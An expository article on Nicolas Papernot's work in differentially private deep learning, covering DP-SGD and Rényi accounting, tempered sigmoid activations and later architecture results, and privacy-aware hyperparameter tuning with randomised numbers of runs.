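# Nicolas Papernot's work on accuracy and privacy accounting in differentially private deep learning

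## Differentially private training and the two problems Papernot took up

Differentially private training fits a machine-learning model to sensitive records, such as medical histories, while limiting how much the finished model can reveal about any one person. It adds random noise during training, which usually makes the model less accurate. Nicolas Papernot, who studies the security and privacy of machine learning, is an associate professor at the University of Toronto and a faculty member of the Vector Institute, a Canadian centre for AI research. The website of his laboratory, CleverHans, also lists him as co-director of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR and as a chair holder at the French institute Inria for 2025–2027.

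While at Google Brain, Papernot co-wrote two papers about practices that make private training less accurate than it could be or less private than it looks. *Tempered Sigmoid Activations for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Papernot, Thakurta and colleagues, 2020) argues that engineers should design neural networks for private training from the start. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) argues that the final privacy accounting should include the privacy lost while searching for good training settings. The second paper lists its authors alphabetically, so their order doesn't show who contributed more.

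### Why trained models leak

Papernot and Abhradeep Thakurta explained the underlying difficulty in an essay published in two versions. The longer version, *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?*, appeared on DifferentialPrivacy.org on 25 October 2021. The shorter version was a guest post in a series run by NIST, the US standards agency. It probably appeared around the turn of the year, and no later than 24 January 2022, when NIST (2022) announced the last post in the series.

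Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, until they capture relationships in the data. A hospital wants those parameters to encode general patterns, such as smokers being more likely to have heart disease, but not the fact that Jane Smith has heart disease. Papernot and Thakurta point out in *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy* that ordinary training does nothing to separate the two.

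Someone who can query the published model can exploit this. In a membership inference attack, the attacker uses the model's predictions to work out whether Jane's record was in the training set. If everyone in that set had cancer, her membership reveals that she had it too. An attacker can also guess at possible training records until the model's response strongly suggests that one of them was in the training set. Some models make guessing unnecessary because they contain training records. For example, a common form of support vector machine stores some of them unchanged.

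Papernot and Thakurta call it a common misconception that a model which performs well on new examples must have learned general patterns rather than details about individuals. Good generalisation concerns the average case, but privacy has to hold for everybody. A diagnostic model could be right about 99 patients in 100 and still expose the one patient whose combination of age, insurer and heart rate is unlike anyone else's, because her record hardly affects the average. However, a differentially private algorithm that does well on its training data will also do well on test data.

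Earlier ways of protecting data, such as k-anonymity, which blurs records until each one matches several others, failed because attackers could bring in outside information. In the well-known Netflix Prize case, researchers identified people in a set of film ratings that Netflix had released without names by matching some of the ratings with ones the same people had posted publicly on the Internet Movie Database. Nobody can list in advance everything an attacker might already know, and differential privacy does not require such a list because it is a condition on the algorithm alone.

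### The guarantee

Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one of them includes a certain person's record and the other does not. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

$$P[M(x)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(x')\in S]+\delta .$$

M is the whole training procedure, and its output is the trained model. Epsilon limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result. With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7, so a result that has a 1% chance without Jane's record has at most about a 2.7% chance with it, plus δ. Delta is roughly the chance that the bound fails. Practitioners usually keep it below one over the number of records, so 10⁻⁵ is small enough for a dataset of 60,000 examples.

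The definition protects whatever counts as one record. Papernot and colleagues note that if a patient contributed five records and the algorithm treats each as a separate example, a guarantee of ε for each record becomes 5ε for the patient when δ = 0.

Much of the definition's usefulness comes from two properties, post-processing and composition. Post-processing means that nothing done to the output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. A hospital can therefore publish the model, compress it or answer a million queries with it without further privacy loss. Composition means that when several private analyses use the same data, their privacy losses add up, so two analyses at ε = 1 together satisfy ε = 2. This lets researchers analyse the privacy of training one step at a time, but it also means that repeated training runs add to the privacy loss.

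### One step of DP-SGD

Neural networks normally learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the computer draws a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error would change with each parameter. It then moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. DP-SGD, the standard private version, alters the gradient before using it to move the parameters.

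Instead of one average gradient for the batch, DP-SGD computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example. It then shortens any gradient longer than the clipping norm C:

$$\tilde g_i = g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert_2}\right).$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the clipping threshold C is 1. If one example's gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5, since 3² + 4² = 25. Clipping divides it by 5, giving (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and points in the same direction. If a second example's gradient is (−0.5, 0.2), it is already shorter than 1, so clipping leaves it unchanged.

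DP-SGD next adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum. The noise has standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. Finally it divides by the batch size B and updates the parameters θ with learning rate η:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_i \tilde g_i+b_t\Big),\qquad b_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I).$$

In the example, the clipped gradients sum to (0.1, 1.0). With σ = 1.1, the noise might be (0.7, −1.2), which would change the sum to (0.8, −0.2) and reverse the sign of the second coordinate. A batch of two is too small for the signal to stand out reliably from the noise. Averaging over a batch of a thousand reduces the noise to a standard deviation of only 0.0011 per coordinate, while the signal that the examples share stays the same size, so private training tends to favour large batches.

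Clipping is what makes the noise sufficient. Adding or removing one example can move the sum by at most C, however strange the example, and noise on the scale of C can hide a movement of that size. The gradient clipping that engineers use to stabilise ordinary training does not have this effect, because it shortens the batch's average gradient and leaves the share of any one example unlimited. (Papernot and colleagues describe the noise as going onto the average, Papernot and Thakurta onto the sum. With a standard deviation of σC the sum is the right place, since one example can move the average by only C/B.)

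The analysis also assumes that each batch is a uniform random sample. An attacker then cannot know whether Jane's record was used in a given step, and this uncertainty strengthens the guarantee. Papernot and Thakurta warn that many implementations instead shuffle the data and work through it in order, which the proof does not cover.

### Adding up the steps

Training takes hundreds or thousands of such steps, and each one uses the data. Converting every step to its own ε and adding these up gives a valid but very pessimistic total, because it effectively assumes that the worst case occurs at every step.

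Rényi differential privacy (RDP) keeps a finer record. It looks at the ratio between the probabilities of an output with and without one person's record, and bounds an average of a power of that ratio. For an order λ > 1, an algorithm is (λ, ε)-RDP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets,

$$D_\lambda\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(x')\big)=\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\log \mathbb E_{Y\sim M(x)}\!\left[\left(\frac{P[M(x)=Y]}{P[M(x')=Y]}\right)^{\lambda-1}\right]\le\varepsilon .$$

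The quantity on the left is the Rényi divergence of order λ. Higher orders give more weight to the rare outputs that would reveal a lot about someone. The ε here is a different quantity from the one in (ε, δ)-DP. It depends on λ, so Papernot and Steinke recommend thinking of it as a function ε(λ).

RDP suits DP-SGD because DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise and repeats the same kind of step. Ignoring the privacy gained from random batches, one step with noise multiplier σ satisfies RDP with ε(λ) = λ/(2σ²) at every order λ. At a fixed order, the ε values of successive steps add, so T steps satisfy RDP with ε(λ) = Tλ/(2σ²). *Building Blocks of Differentially Private Training*, a 2025 ICLR Blogposts tutorial, gives the rule for converting this to the usual form: an algorithm that is (λ, ε)-RDP is also (ε + log(1/δ)/(λ − 1), δ)-DP for any δ above zero. The first term grows with λ and the second shrinks,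 so software computes the total at many orders and keeps the smallest.

Adding the RDP guarantees before converting gives a much smaller ε than converting each step first. For 100 steps with σ = 20 and δ = 10⁻⁵, again without random batches, the RDP total is 0.125λ, the best order is about 10.6, and the converted guarantee is ε ≈ 2.5. Converting each step separately, with a hundredth of δ for each, and then adding gives ε ≈ 28.5 for the same training run. Advanced composition, a sharper general rule, lowers that only to about 24.

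The formula also implies that σ has to grow with the square root of T to hold Tλ/(2σ²) constant, so four times as many training steps require twice the noise. The long version of the essay states this correctly, but the NIST version omits the square root. Either way, somebody has to tune the number of steps.

### What stood in the way of deployment

By 2021, free software for DP-SGD was available for the main machine-learning frameworks, and Papernot and Thakurta asked what still kept people from using it. The first obstacle they discuss is accuracy. Real data often have long tails. A hospital has few patients with any given rare disease, for example, and an algorithm that must not depend on any one record will struggle to learn from so few. A smaller ε also tends to make a model less accurate, though their essay does not treat this as a law. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, is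 more optimistic. It says a private model can often come close to a non-private one given enough computation and either a large enough training set or extra non-private data. A hospital with a few thousand records would probably struggle to meet those conditions.

The second obstacle is the extra computation. Graphics processors are fast at averaging gradients over a batch, but DP-SGD needs each example's gradient separately. PATE, an alternative that Papernot helped invent, also requires extra computation because it trains many ordinary models on separate slices of the data. It releases only a noisy count of their votes. Papernot and Thakurta thought that newer software had mostly dealt with the computing obstacle.

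The third, the choice of privacy budget, is harder to resolve. Epsilon allows comparisons between two analyses, but the mathematics doesn't determine how small it should be, and useful models often need an ε at which the formal guarantee is weak. The field has not agreed on an answer. The ICLR Blogposts tutorial treats ε ≤ 1 as a common target for strong privacy and double-digit values as weak. Joseph Near and David Darais, who introduced the guest authors in the NIST series, were more relaxed in its closing post, NIST's *Differential Privacy*. They reported a broad consensus that values below 5 give strong protection, and growing experience that values from 5 to 20 are robust in a variety of settings. Under the formal definition, one person's record can multiply the probability of an outcome by as much as about 148 at ε = 5, and by nearly half a billion at ε = 20. Near and Darais were relying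 on experience, as no one had yet mounted a successful privacy attack on the deployed systems they listed.

Papernot and Thakurta encourage practitioners to attack their own models, a practice now known as privacy auditing, because the results help them interpret an abstract ε. They also caution that an attack measures only what one adversary can do, while the guarantee covers every adversary, including those with better methods or more outside knowledge. A failed attack therefore does not prove that a model is private. It can suggest that the real leakage is lower than the proven bound, which is useful to know when the bound is high.

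The essay closes with research problems that were still open, including how to design the network and how to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed outside the training run. The two papers address these two problems.

Papernot and colleagues observe that privacy had been "mostly an afterthought" in network design. Engineers took a network that did well in ordinary training, swapped the optimiser for DP-SGD and accepted the loss of accuracy. Long tails in the data may explain part of that loss on hospital data, but Papernot and colleagues note that long tails do not explain it on simple image benchmarks, which ordinary networks handle easily. They attribute some of the loss to networks that produce large gradients, which DP-SGD then clips. Their remedy is to replace the usual activation functions with bounded ones called tempered sigmoids.

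The other problem is accounting for the privacy lost while searching for good training settings. Finding a good learning rate, clipping norm or number of steps normally means training many times and keeping the best result. Papernot and Steinke also count details of the network's architecture among these settings, so improving the design can add to the search. They write that the privacy loss from this search is in practice "often ignored entirely". The ICLR Blogposts tutorial, for example, picks its clipping norm by looking at a training run without any privacy, though it notes that proper training would have to account for this. If a team trains fifty models at ε = 1 each and publishes the best, reporting ε = 1 leaves out the other forty-nine training runs on the same data. Plain composition would give ε = 50, which is a valid bound but a very weak guarantee.

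## Choosing activation functions for private training

A neural network applies an activation function to each neuron's weighted input before passing the result to the next layer. The usual choice is ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its output has no upper limit. In the July 2020 version of the tempered sigmoid paper, Papernot and colleagues object to carrying over this choice and others from ordinary training, and propose choosing architectures for private training from the start.

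The same five researchers had made the proposal in a 2019 manuscript, "Making the Shoe Fit", whose subtitle lists architectures, initialisations and tuning. Klause, Ziller and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially private training of residual networks with scale normalisation*, cite the manuscript to support the hypothesis that private training needs specialised architectures. *SmoothNets* (2022) cites it as evidence that some architectures lose far more accuracy than others under DP-SGD. The tempered sigmoid paper narrows the proposal to the activation function, which makes it easier to test because an engineer can swap that function without changing anything else, including the privacy analysis.

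### How ReLU makes clipping worse

Clipping does little harm when most examples' gradients are already about as long as the clipping norm C. When some are much longer, clipping changes the direction of the update as well as its size. Suppose two examples have gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1), and C is 1. Their true sum is (10, 1), which points almost entirely along the first coordinate. After clipping, the sum is (1, 1), which weights both coordinates equally. Raising C to 10 would restore the direction but also multiply the noise by ten.

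The gradient for a weight is the error signal at the neuron multiplied by the activation coming in through that weight, so large activations lead to large gradients. Papernot and colleagues suspected that ReLU activations, which have no upper bound, grow during private training and that clipping then discards more of the gradient signal.

They checked this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by tracking the size of the first layer's activations during training. With ReLU, the activations were about three times larger under DP-SGD than in ordinary training. Replacing ReLU with tanh, whose output stays between −1 and 1, brought them back to roughly the non-private level. For the published AAAI version, Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients before clipping. The ReLU network's gradients were more than five times larger with privacy than without it, and a bounded activation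 function again removed the difference. They report the same pattern on their other datasets.

The paper doesn't explain why private training inflates the activations. A plausible reason is that the noise moves the weights randomly, which tends to make them larger. The measurements also don't show whether the bound alone explains tanh's advantage. Tanh differs from ReLU in other ways, such as producing negative outputs, so a comparison with a capped ReLU would have been useful.

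### The formula and the gradient bound

A tempered sigmoid has three adjustable numbers, the scale s, the inverse temperature T and the offset o:

$$\phi_{s,T,o}(x)=\frac{s}{1+e^{-Tx}}-o .$$

Its output always lies between −o and s − o. A larger T makes the curve steeper. Setting s = 2, T = 2 and o = 1 gives

$$\frac{2}{1+e^{-2x}}-1=\frac{1-e^{-2x}}{1+e^{-2x}}=\tanh(x),$$

so tanh is one member of the family.

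To explain why such functions should help, Papernot and colleagues analyse logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers. It multiplies an example's features z by parameters θ and predicts a label y that is either +1 or −1. With an inverse temperature T in the loss, the loss and its gradient are

$$\ell=\ln\!\left(1+e^{-yT\langle z,\theta\rangle}\right),\qquad \nabla_\theta \ell=\frac{-T\,y\,z}{1+e^{\,yT\langle z,\theta\rangle}} .$$

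The denominator is always greater than 1 and y has size 1, so the gradient's length is at most |T|·‖z‖. If the features have length 2, T = 2 allows gradients up to length 4, while T = 0.5 keeps them below length 1, so clipping to norm 1 would not change them. With k classes instead of two, the bound becomes √k·|T|·‖z‖.

The AAAI version adds a theorem for the two-class case without noise. When features have length at most 1, clipping increases the training loss by an amount at most proportional to max(T − C, 0), so it adds no loss when T ≤ C.

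This is correct but explains less than it seems to, because lowering the inverse temperature T in logistic regression is just another way of raising the clipping norm. T only appears multiplied by the parameters θ, so after rescaling θ, training with inverse temperature T, clipping norm C and learning rate η is equivalent to training with T = 1, clipping norm C/T and learning rate ηT². The noise multiplier and privacy guarantee stay the same. Papernot and colleagues cite earlier work that found no improvement from tuning the clipping norm.

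The theorem is also about the loss at the output, whereas the experiments replace the activation functions in the hidden layers. If a small T were the source of the benefit, the best functions should have had small values of T. Papernot and colleagues averaged the settings of the best-performing tenth of the functions they tried, and got T = 2.27 on MNIST, 2.61 on FashionMNIST and 3.00 on CIFAR-10. A tempered sigmoid's greatest slope is sT/4, which is between 1.1 and 1.5 for the three averages. That is steeper than tanh or ReLU, whose slopes never exceed 1.

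The successful functions do restrict the range of their output, which for the MNIST average runs from −1.15 to 0.82. This suggests that the other factor in the bound, the feature length ‖z‖, matters. In a deep network, the features reaching the output layer are the activations of the last hidden layer, which has 32 neurons in the MNIST network. With tanh, the length of this activation vector can't exceed √32, or about 5.7, but with ReLU it has no limit. This account agrees with the measured activations and gradients, which are more direct evidence for the mechanism than the theorem is.

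### Results on three image benchmarks

The main experiments compare ReLU with tempered sigmoids on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Papernot and colleagues trained small convolutional networks, the standard type for images. For each dataset, they set ε to the value used in the best earlier result, and they kept δ at 10⁻⁵ throughout.

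| Dataset | ε | DP-SGD with ReLU | DP-SGD with tanh | ReLU without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.93 | 96.6% | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 2.7 | 81.9% | 86.1% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.53 | 61.6% | 66.2% | 76.6% |

Replacing ReLU with tanh recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to private training on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and a little under a third of it on CIFAR-10. In ordinary training, the two functions scored about the same on MNIST and FashionMNIST, so the gain is specific to private training. In a preliminary check, accuracy also varied less between classes with tanh than with ReLU.

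The comparison was reasonably fair because Papernot and colleagues tuned the number of filters, learning rate, optimiser, batch size and number of passes through the data separately for each activation function. Tuning mattered most on CIFAR-10. With every other setting identical to the ReLU network's, tanh averaged 63.8% accuracy over ten runs, so about half of its 4.6-point gain over ReLU came from the switch itself and the rest came with tuning. Tuning did not improve ReLU's final scores, which equal the earlier published ones on all three datasets.

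Every accuracy in the table comes from such a search, but the ε in the AAAI version covers only the final training run, not the privacy loss from the search.

Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, independently reproduced the accuracies of these networks using their own search over settings. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, reran eleven techniques for private training, but not tempered sigmoids, which appear only in the survey part of the paper.

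Bao and Bindschaedler trained one private network on CIFAR-10 five hundred times at ε = 8, changing only the random seed. Accuracy ranged from 64.1% to 68.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Their network was different, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much accuracy varies by chance, but a gain of 4.6 points is unlikely to be luck.

### Better features and larger networks

Tramèr and Boneh soon improved on the CIFAR-10 record. They questioned whether private training should learn low-level image features at all, so they passed each image through a ScatterNet, a fixed set of wavelet filters that respond to features such as edges, and trained only a linear classifier on the output. Because the filters don't depend on the training data, they use none of the privacy budget. On CIFAR-10, this model matched the tanh network's 66.2% accuracy at ε = 2.6 instead of 7.53. On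 FashionMNIST, it reached 89.5%, compared with 86.1% for the tanh network at the same ε.

Their explanation concerns training speed more than clipping, though the two ideas are compatible. They found that at low learning rates, training progresses at a similar pace with and without privacy, and that handcrafted features let a model learn more in the limited number of steps a privacy budget allows. On CIFAR-10, placing a small convolutional network on top of the fixed filters raised accuracy at ε = 3 from 67.0% to 69.3%.

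Other researchers continued to design networks for private training. The *SmoothNets* architecture, built from components that did well under DP-SGD, reached 73.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 7. *On the Importance of Architecture and Feature Selection* (2022) proposed algorithms that search for an architecture while accounting for the search's own privacy loss.

The most serious challenge to the *ab initio* argument came from a type of network that already worked well without privacy. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) trained a standard 40-layer Wide-ResNet to 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 without any extra data. At ε = 2 it reached 65.9%, about the same as the tanh network at ε = 7.53.

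Klause and colleagues reached 82.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with a 16-layer Wide-ResNet of about 2.75 million parameters, which counts against the tempered sigmoid paper's preference for small models. Papernot and colleagues, whose own CIFAR-10 network has roughly 0.6 million parameters, had reasoned that extra parameters hurt private training because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters and clipping leaves each parameter a smaller share of the gradient.

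Part of the improvement came from two training techniques that De and colleagues added. Klause and colleagues point out that the Wide-ResNet reached only about 71% without them. One technique averages the weights over the course of training. The other computes gradients for several altered copies of an image, such as shifted or mirrored ones, and averages those gradients before clipping, so the image still contributes only one clipped gradient.

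These networks do not rely on bounded activation functions either. De and colleagues stress that all their architectures are standard, and Bao and Bindschaedler's implementation of the Wide-ResNet uses ReLU. The networks instead control their activations with group normalisation, which rescales the activations within each image to a common mean and spread. Klause and colleagues added another normalisation step where the average activation had drifted to 0.72. This step brought the average back to zero and raised the accuracy of their Wide-ResNet from 81.25% to 82.5%.

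The evidence for that extra step is weak. When Bao and Bindschaedler added it to a plain Wide-ResNet, accuracy rose by about one point, with a spread between runs of 1.2 points. Accuracy fell slightly when they combined it with averaging over altered images. The order of the layers had a much larger effect. At the same ε, accuracy ranged from 65.7% to 74.1% depending on how they arranged ReLU and normalisation inside the network.

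Papernot and colleagues were right that details which barely matter in ordinary training can matter a great deal in private training, and probably right that the scale of the activations is one of them. A bounded activation function is one way to control that scale, but the later results show that networks can reach high accuracy without one. Those results don't show whether tanh would still help a network that already has group normalisation.

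### A higher FashionMNIST score with a narrower guarantee

In *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) reported 91.1% accuracy on FashionMNIST at ε = 2, five points above the tempered sigmoid result and at a smaller ε. Their method randomises the network's output probabilities for each training example, then computes the loss and gradient from the randomised values, without clipping the gradients or adding noise to them.

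The two values of ε describe different protections. DP-SGD protects the whole record, including its label, while Rao and colleagues aim to protect only the input image and treat the label as public. That may suit some applications, but in a hospital's data the label is often the diagnosis, which the patient most wants to keep private. Rao and colleagues also use a different network, which reaches 93.1% without privacy, compared with 89.4% for the one in the tempered sigmoid paper.

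The proof also has a gap, because it treats the gradient computation as post-processing even though that computation uses the original data again. Each weight's gradient includes an activation that the network calculated from the raw image, and the randomised probabilities do not hide it. As written, the proof does not establish even the narrower guarantee, so the 91.1% is not a sound benchmark for private training.

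### Medical images and pre-trained networks

All the evidence for tempered sigmoids comes from three benchmarks of everyday objects and digits, none of which are sensitive. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, tested whether findings from such data hold for chest X-rays and retinal photographs. The techniques that De and colleagues had combined successfully on CIFAR-10 gave mixed results on both.

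The ranking of whole approaches also changed. Mokhtari and colleagues scored the retinal models by AUC, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. At ε = 8, a Wide-ResNet trained from scratch scored 57.7%, while a network on top of Tramèr and Boneh's fixed filters scored 67.4%. The case for large networks trained from scratch therefore looks weaker on this kind of data. Mokhtari and colleagues used tanh-type activations in some of their models but did not compare them with ReLU, so their results provide little evidence about whether Papernot's remedy works on medical images.

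Instead of training from scratch, many teams now start with a network trained on public images and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it, or adapt it to the private data. Papernot applied his argument to this setting in a 2022 paper with Cattan, Choquette-Choo and Thakurta, "Fine-Tuning with Differential Privacy Necessitates an Additional Hyperparameter Search". They argued that engineers should choose which layers to fine-tune with privacy in mind, instead of copying the practice from ordinary training. With a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, they reached 77.9% accuracy on the hundred-class CIFAR-100 dataset at ε = 2. De and colleagues had reported 74.7% at the same ε, also after pre-training on ImageNet.

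The recipe was to fine-tune the first and last layers. It is one of the techniques that Bao and Bindschaedler reran, and their results in the original setting were consistent with the original ones. They then tried it on a vision transformer, a different type of network, with six datasets that included satellite and skin-lesion images. There it did no better than fine-tuning only the last layer, and in some cases it did worse than fine-tuning the whole network. The best choice of layers seems to depend on the model and the data, so a team has to search for it too.

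## How hyperparameter tuning leaks data and how random repetition limits the leak

Tuning hyperparameters uses the training data, so the chosen settings can reveal something about that data. A hyperparameter is usually one number or one choice from a short list, which limits how much it can reveal, but Papernot and Steinke constructed an example in which a single number is enough to leak information about the training data.

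### A leak through one number

They drew 40 points on a plane from two clusters, one for each class, and trained a support vector machine to separate the classes with a straight line. Training had no privacy protection and minimised

$$\lVert w\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\max\{0,\;1-y(w\cdot x+b)\},$$

where w and b define the line and y is the point's class, +1 or −1. The hyperparameter α, which they call the regularisation weight, sets the penalty for points that lie on the wrong side of the line or too close to it.

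On the original 40 points, raising α only lowered the model's accuracy. Papernot and Steinke then added eight outliers, labelled as one class but placed much closer to the centre of the other, and accuracy peaked at an α of about 8. Anyone who learned that the best α was 8 could infer that the outliers were in the training set without querying the model. This is a problem for teams that tune without privacy and then train once with DP-SGD at the chosen settings, because the ε of the final run does not cover what the settings reveal.

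The data are synthetic and designed to produce the effect, so the example doesn't show how often real tuning leaks. It also adds eight points at once, while differential privacy concerns one person's record. Even a properly private search protects groups less well than individuals. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, analyse a version of RDP in which the privacy bound for a group of k people is k² times the bound for one person, or 64 times for a group of eight.

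The example still matters for individual privacy, because if the tuning procedure is deterministic and someone adds the outliers one at a time, one of those records must change the chosen α. A deterministic procedure whose output changes with a single record can't be differentially private at any finite ε with δ below 1. An attacker would need to know almost all of the other records to exploit this, but differential privacy is meant to protect against such attackers.

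### Why a fixed number of runs can cost the full price

The obvious fix is to train every candidate with DP-SGD and publish only the best. If each of k runs is ε-DP, the whole search is kε-DP by composition. Papernot and Steinke show that in the worst case the true privacy loss is no lower, even though k − 1 of the models stay secret.

Their example uses randomised response, a survey technique in which people sometimes give a false answer at random. The base algorithm has two results, good and bad. It returns the bad one with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) on dataset x and 1/(1 + e^ε) on the neighbouring dataset x′. The ratio of these probabilities is e^ε, so one run is ε-DP. The best of k runs is bad only if all k runs are bad, so the ratio becomes e^{kε}.

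With ε = 1, a single run gives a bad result 73% of the time on x and 27% of the time on x′. The best of ten runs is bad about 4.4% of the time on x, but about twice in a million searches on x′. An observer who sees a bad result from the search can be almost certain that the dataset was x.

Such revealing results are rare, so the example is less damaging once the guarantee allows a small δ. But Liu and Talwar (2018) show in *Private Selection from Private Candidates* that, with enough candidates, publishing the best of a fixed number can still result in a privacy loss on the order of ln(1/δ) times ε, even with this allowance. When δ is one in a million, ln(1/δ) is about 14.

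A bad result reveals so much because the observer knows that all ten runs failed. If the number of runs is random and secret, a bad result might only mean that the search stopped early. Liu and Talwar's method stops with probability γ after each run. When it stops, it publishes the best result so far. The number of runs therefore follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/γ.

Let p be the probability that one run gives a particular result, p₀ the probability that it gives a strictly better one, and p₁ = p₀ + p. The search publishes that result with probability

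$$\frac{\gamma\,p}{\big(\gamma+(1-\gamma)p_0\big)\big(\gamma+(1-\gamma)p_1\big)} .$$

Changing one person's record changes each of p, p₀ and p₁ by a factor of at most e^ε, so the whole expression changes by a factor of at most e^{3ε}. The search is therefore 3ε-DP, however many runs it makes on average. In the randomised-response example with γ = 0.1, which also averages ten runs, the published result is bad 21% of the time on x and 3.5% of the time on x′, a ratio of 6, down from about 22,000.

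### The algorithm and its assumptions

Papernot and Steinke generalise this to other distributions and to RDP, which makes it usable with DP-SGD. Given m possible settings, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw the number of runs, K, from a chosen distribution.
2. For each run, pick one of the m settings uniformly at random and train a model privately with it.
3. Publish the best model and its settings, and nothing else.

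They note that this is close to random search, which many engineers already use. The guarantee holds only if K and the losing models stay secret. If an observer learned that K was ten, only the guarantee for a fixed ten repetitions would apply.

All candidates must also satisfy the same privacy bound, so a team comparing different noise multipliers has to use the bound of the least private candidate. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) later removed this restriction. In its algorithm, publishing the result of an εᵢ-DP candidate incurs a privacy loss of roughly 2εᵢ, even if the search also ran candidates with a larger ε.

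Tuning requires ranking the results, usually by an accuracy score. Scoring models uses extra privacy budget when done on the training data, but not when done on separate held-out data. If the held-out data are also sensitive, Ghazi and colleagues suggest adding noise to protect them.

Finally, the choice of settings can't depend on earlier results. This rules out adaptive methods that focus on promising settings as the search goes on. Papernot and Steinke say these methods would need a separate analysis.

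### The main theorem

The main result covers a family called the truncated negative binomial distribution. It has a shape parameter η > −1 and a second parameter γ between 0 and 1, which sets the mean once η is fixed. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

$$P[K=k]=\frac{(1-\gamma)^k}{\gamma^{-\eta}-1}\prod_{\ell=0}^{k-1}\frac{\ell+\eta}{\ell+1}\quad(\eta\neq0),\qquad P[K=k]=\frac{(1-\gamma)^k}{k\,\log(1/\gamma)}\quad(\eta=0).$$

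Setting η = 1 gives the geometric distribution that Liu and Talwar used, and η = 0 gives the logarithmic distribution. Suppose the base algorithm, including the random choice of settings, satisfies (λ, ε)-RDP and also (λ̂, ε̂)-RDP at a second order λ̂. Then the whole search satisfies (λ, ε′)-RDP with

$$\varepsilon'=\varepsilon+(1+\eta)\Big(1-\frac1{\hat\lambda}\Big)\hat\varepsilon+\frac{(1+\eta)\log(1/\gamma)}{\hat\lambda}+\frac{\log \mathbb E[K]}{\lambda-1}.$$

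The first term, ε, is the privacy loss from the one run whose result becomes public. The two terms containing λ̂ are the privacy loss from selecting that run. Raising λ̂ usually increases the ε̂ term and always shrinks the log(1/γ) term, so the analyst picks the λ̂ that minimises their sum. The last term depends on the average number of runs, but only through its logarithm.

For pure DP, where δ = 0, both orders go to infinity. The logarithmic terms vanish and leave

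$$\varepsilon'=(2+\eta)\,\varepsilon .$$

Liu and Talwar's factor of 3 is the case η = 1, and the logarithmic distribution lowers the factor to 2. The factor no longer depends on the average number of runs.

Negative values of η reduce the factor below 2, but they make the search much less useful. At η = −0.5 the factor is 1.5, and at least half of all searches stop after a single run, whatever the mean. This is consistent with Liu and Talwar's proof that, with many candidates, no reasonably useful selection method can in general keep the privacy loss much below 2ε. The RDP bound is also nearly tight in general, though not for DP-SGD, according to *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024).

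### Why randomness helps

The proof uses the probability generating function of K, f(x) = E[x^K]. If one run has probability x of giving a result no better than y, then all K runs do so with probability f(x). The probability that y is the best result is therefore f(x) minus f(w), where w is the probability that one run gives a result worse than y. This difference equals the probability that one run gives y, multiplied by the average of f′ between w and x.

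Changing one person's record changes the probability of y in one run by a factor of at most e^ε. The rest of the privacy loss comes from the change in the slope f′, so the number of runs needs to come from a distribution whose f′ changes slowly.

If K is always k, then f′(x) = kx^{k−1}. A factor of e^ε in x becomes a factor of e^{(k−1)ε} in the slope, which brings the total back to kε. For the truncated negative binomial distribution, the slope is proportional to

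$$\big(\gamma+(1-\gamma)(1-x)\big)^{-(1+\eta)} .$$

Here 1 − x is the probability of a result better than y, which also changes by at most a factor of e^ε. Adding the constant γ can only reduce the change. The slope therefore changes by at most a factor of e^{(1+η)ε}, which gives (2 + η)ε in total. Papernot and Steinke found the distribution by working backwards from the generating function they wanted.

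For RDP, the same reasoning leads to a general bound for any distribution of K. If A and Q are the outputs of the search and of a single run on one dataset, and A′ and Q′ are those on its neighbour, then

$$D_\lambda(A\|A')\le D_\lambda(Q\|Q')+\frac1{\lambda-1}\log\!\big(f'(q)^{\lambda}f'(q')^{1-\lambda}\big),$$

where q and q′ come from applying the same post-processing to Q and Q′, so the base algorithm's guarantee keeps them close.

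The Poisson distribution, which clusters more tightly around its mean μ, gives a different trade-off. If the base algorithm satisfies (λ, ε)-RDP and (ε̂, δ̂)-DP, and e^ε̂ ≤ 1 + 1/(λ − 1), then the search satisfies (λ, ε′)-RDP with

$$\varepsilon'=\varepsilon+\mu\,\hat\delta+\frac{\log\mu}{\lambda-1}.$$

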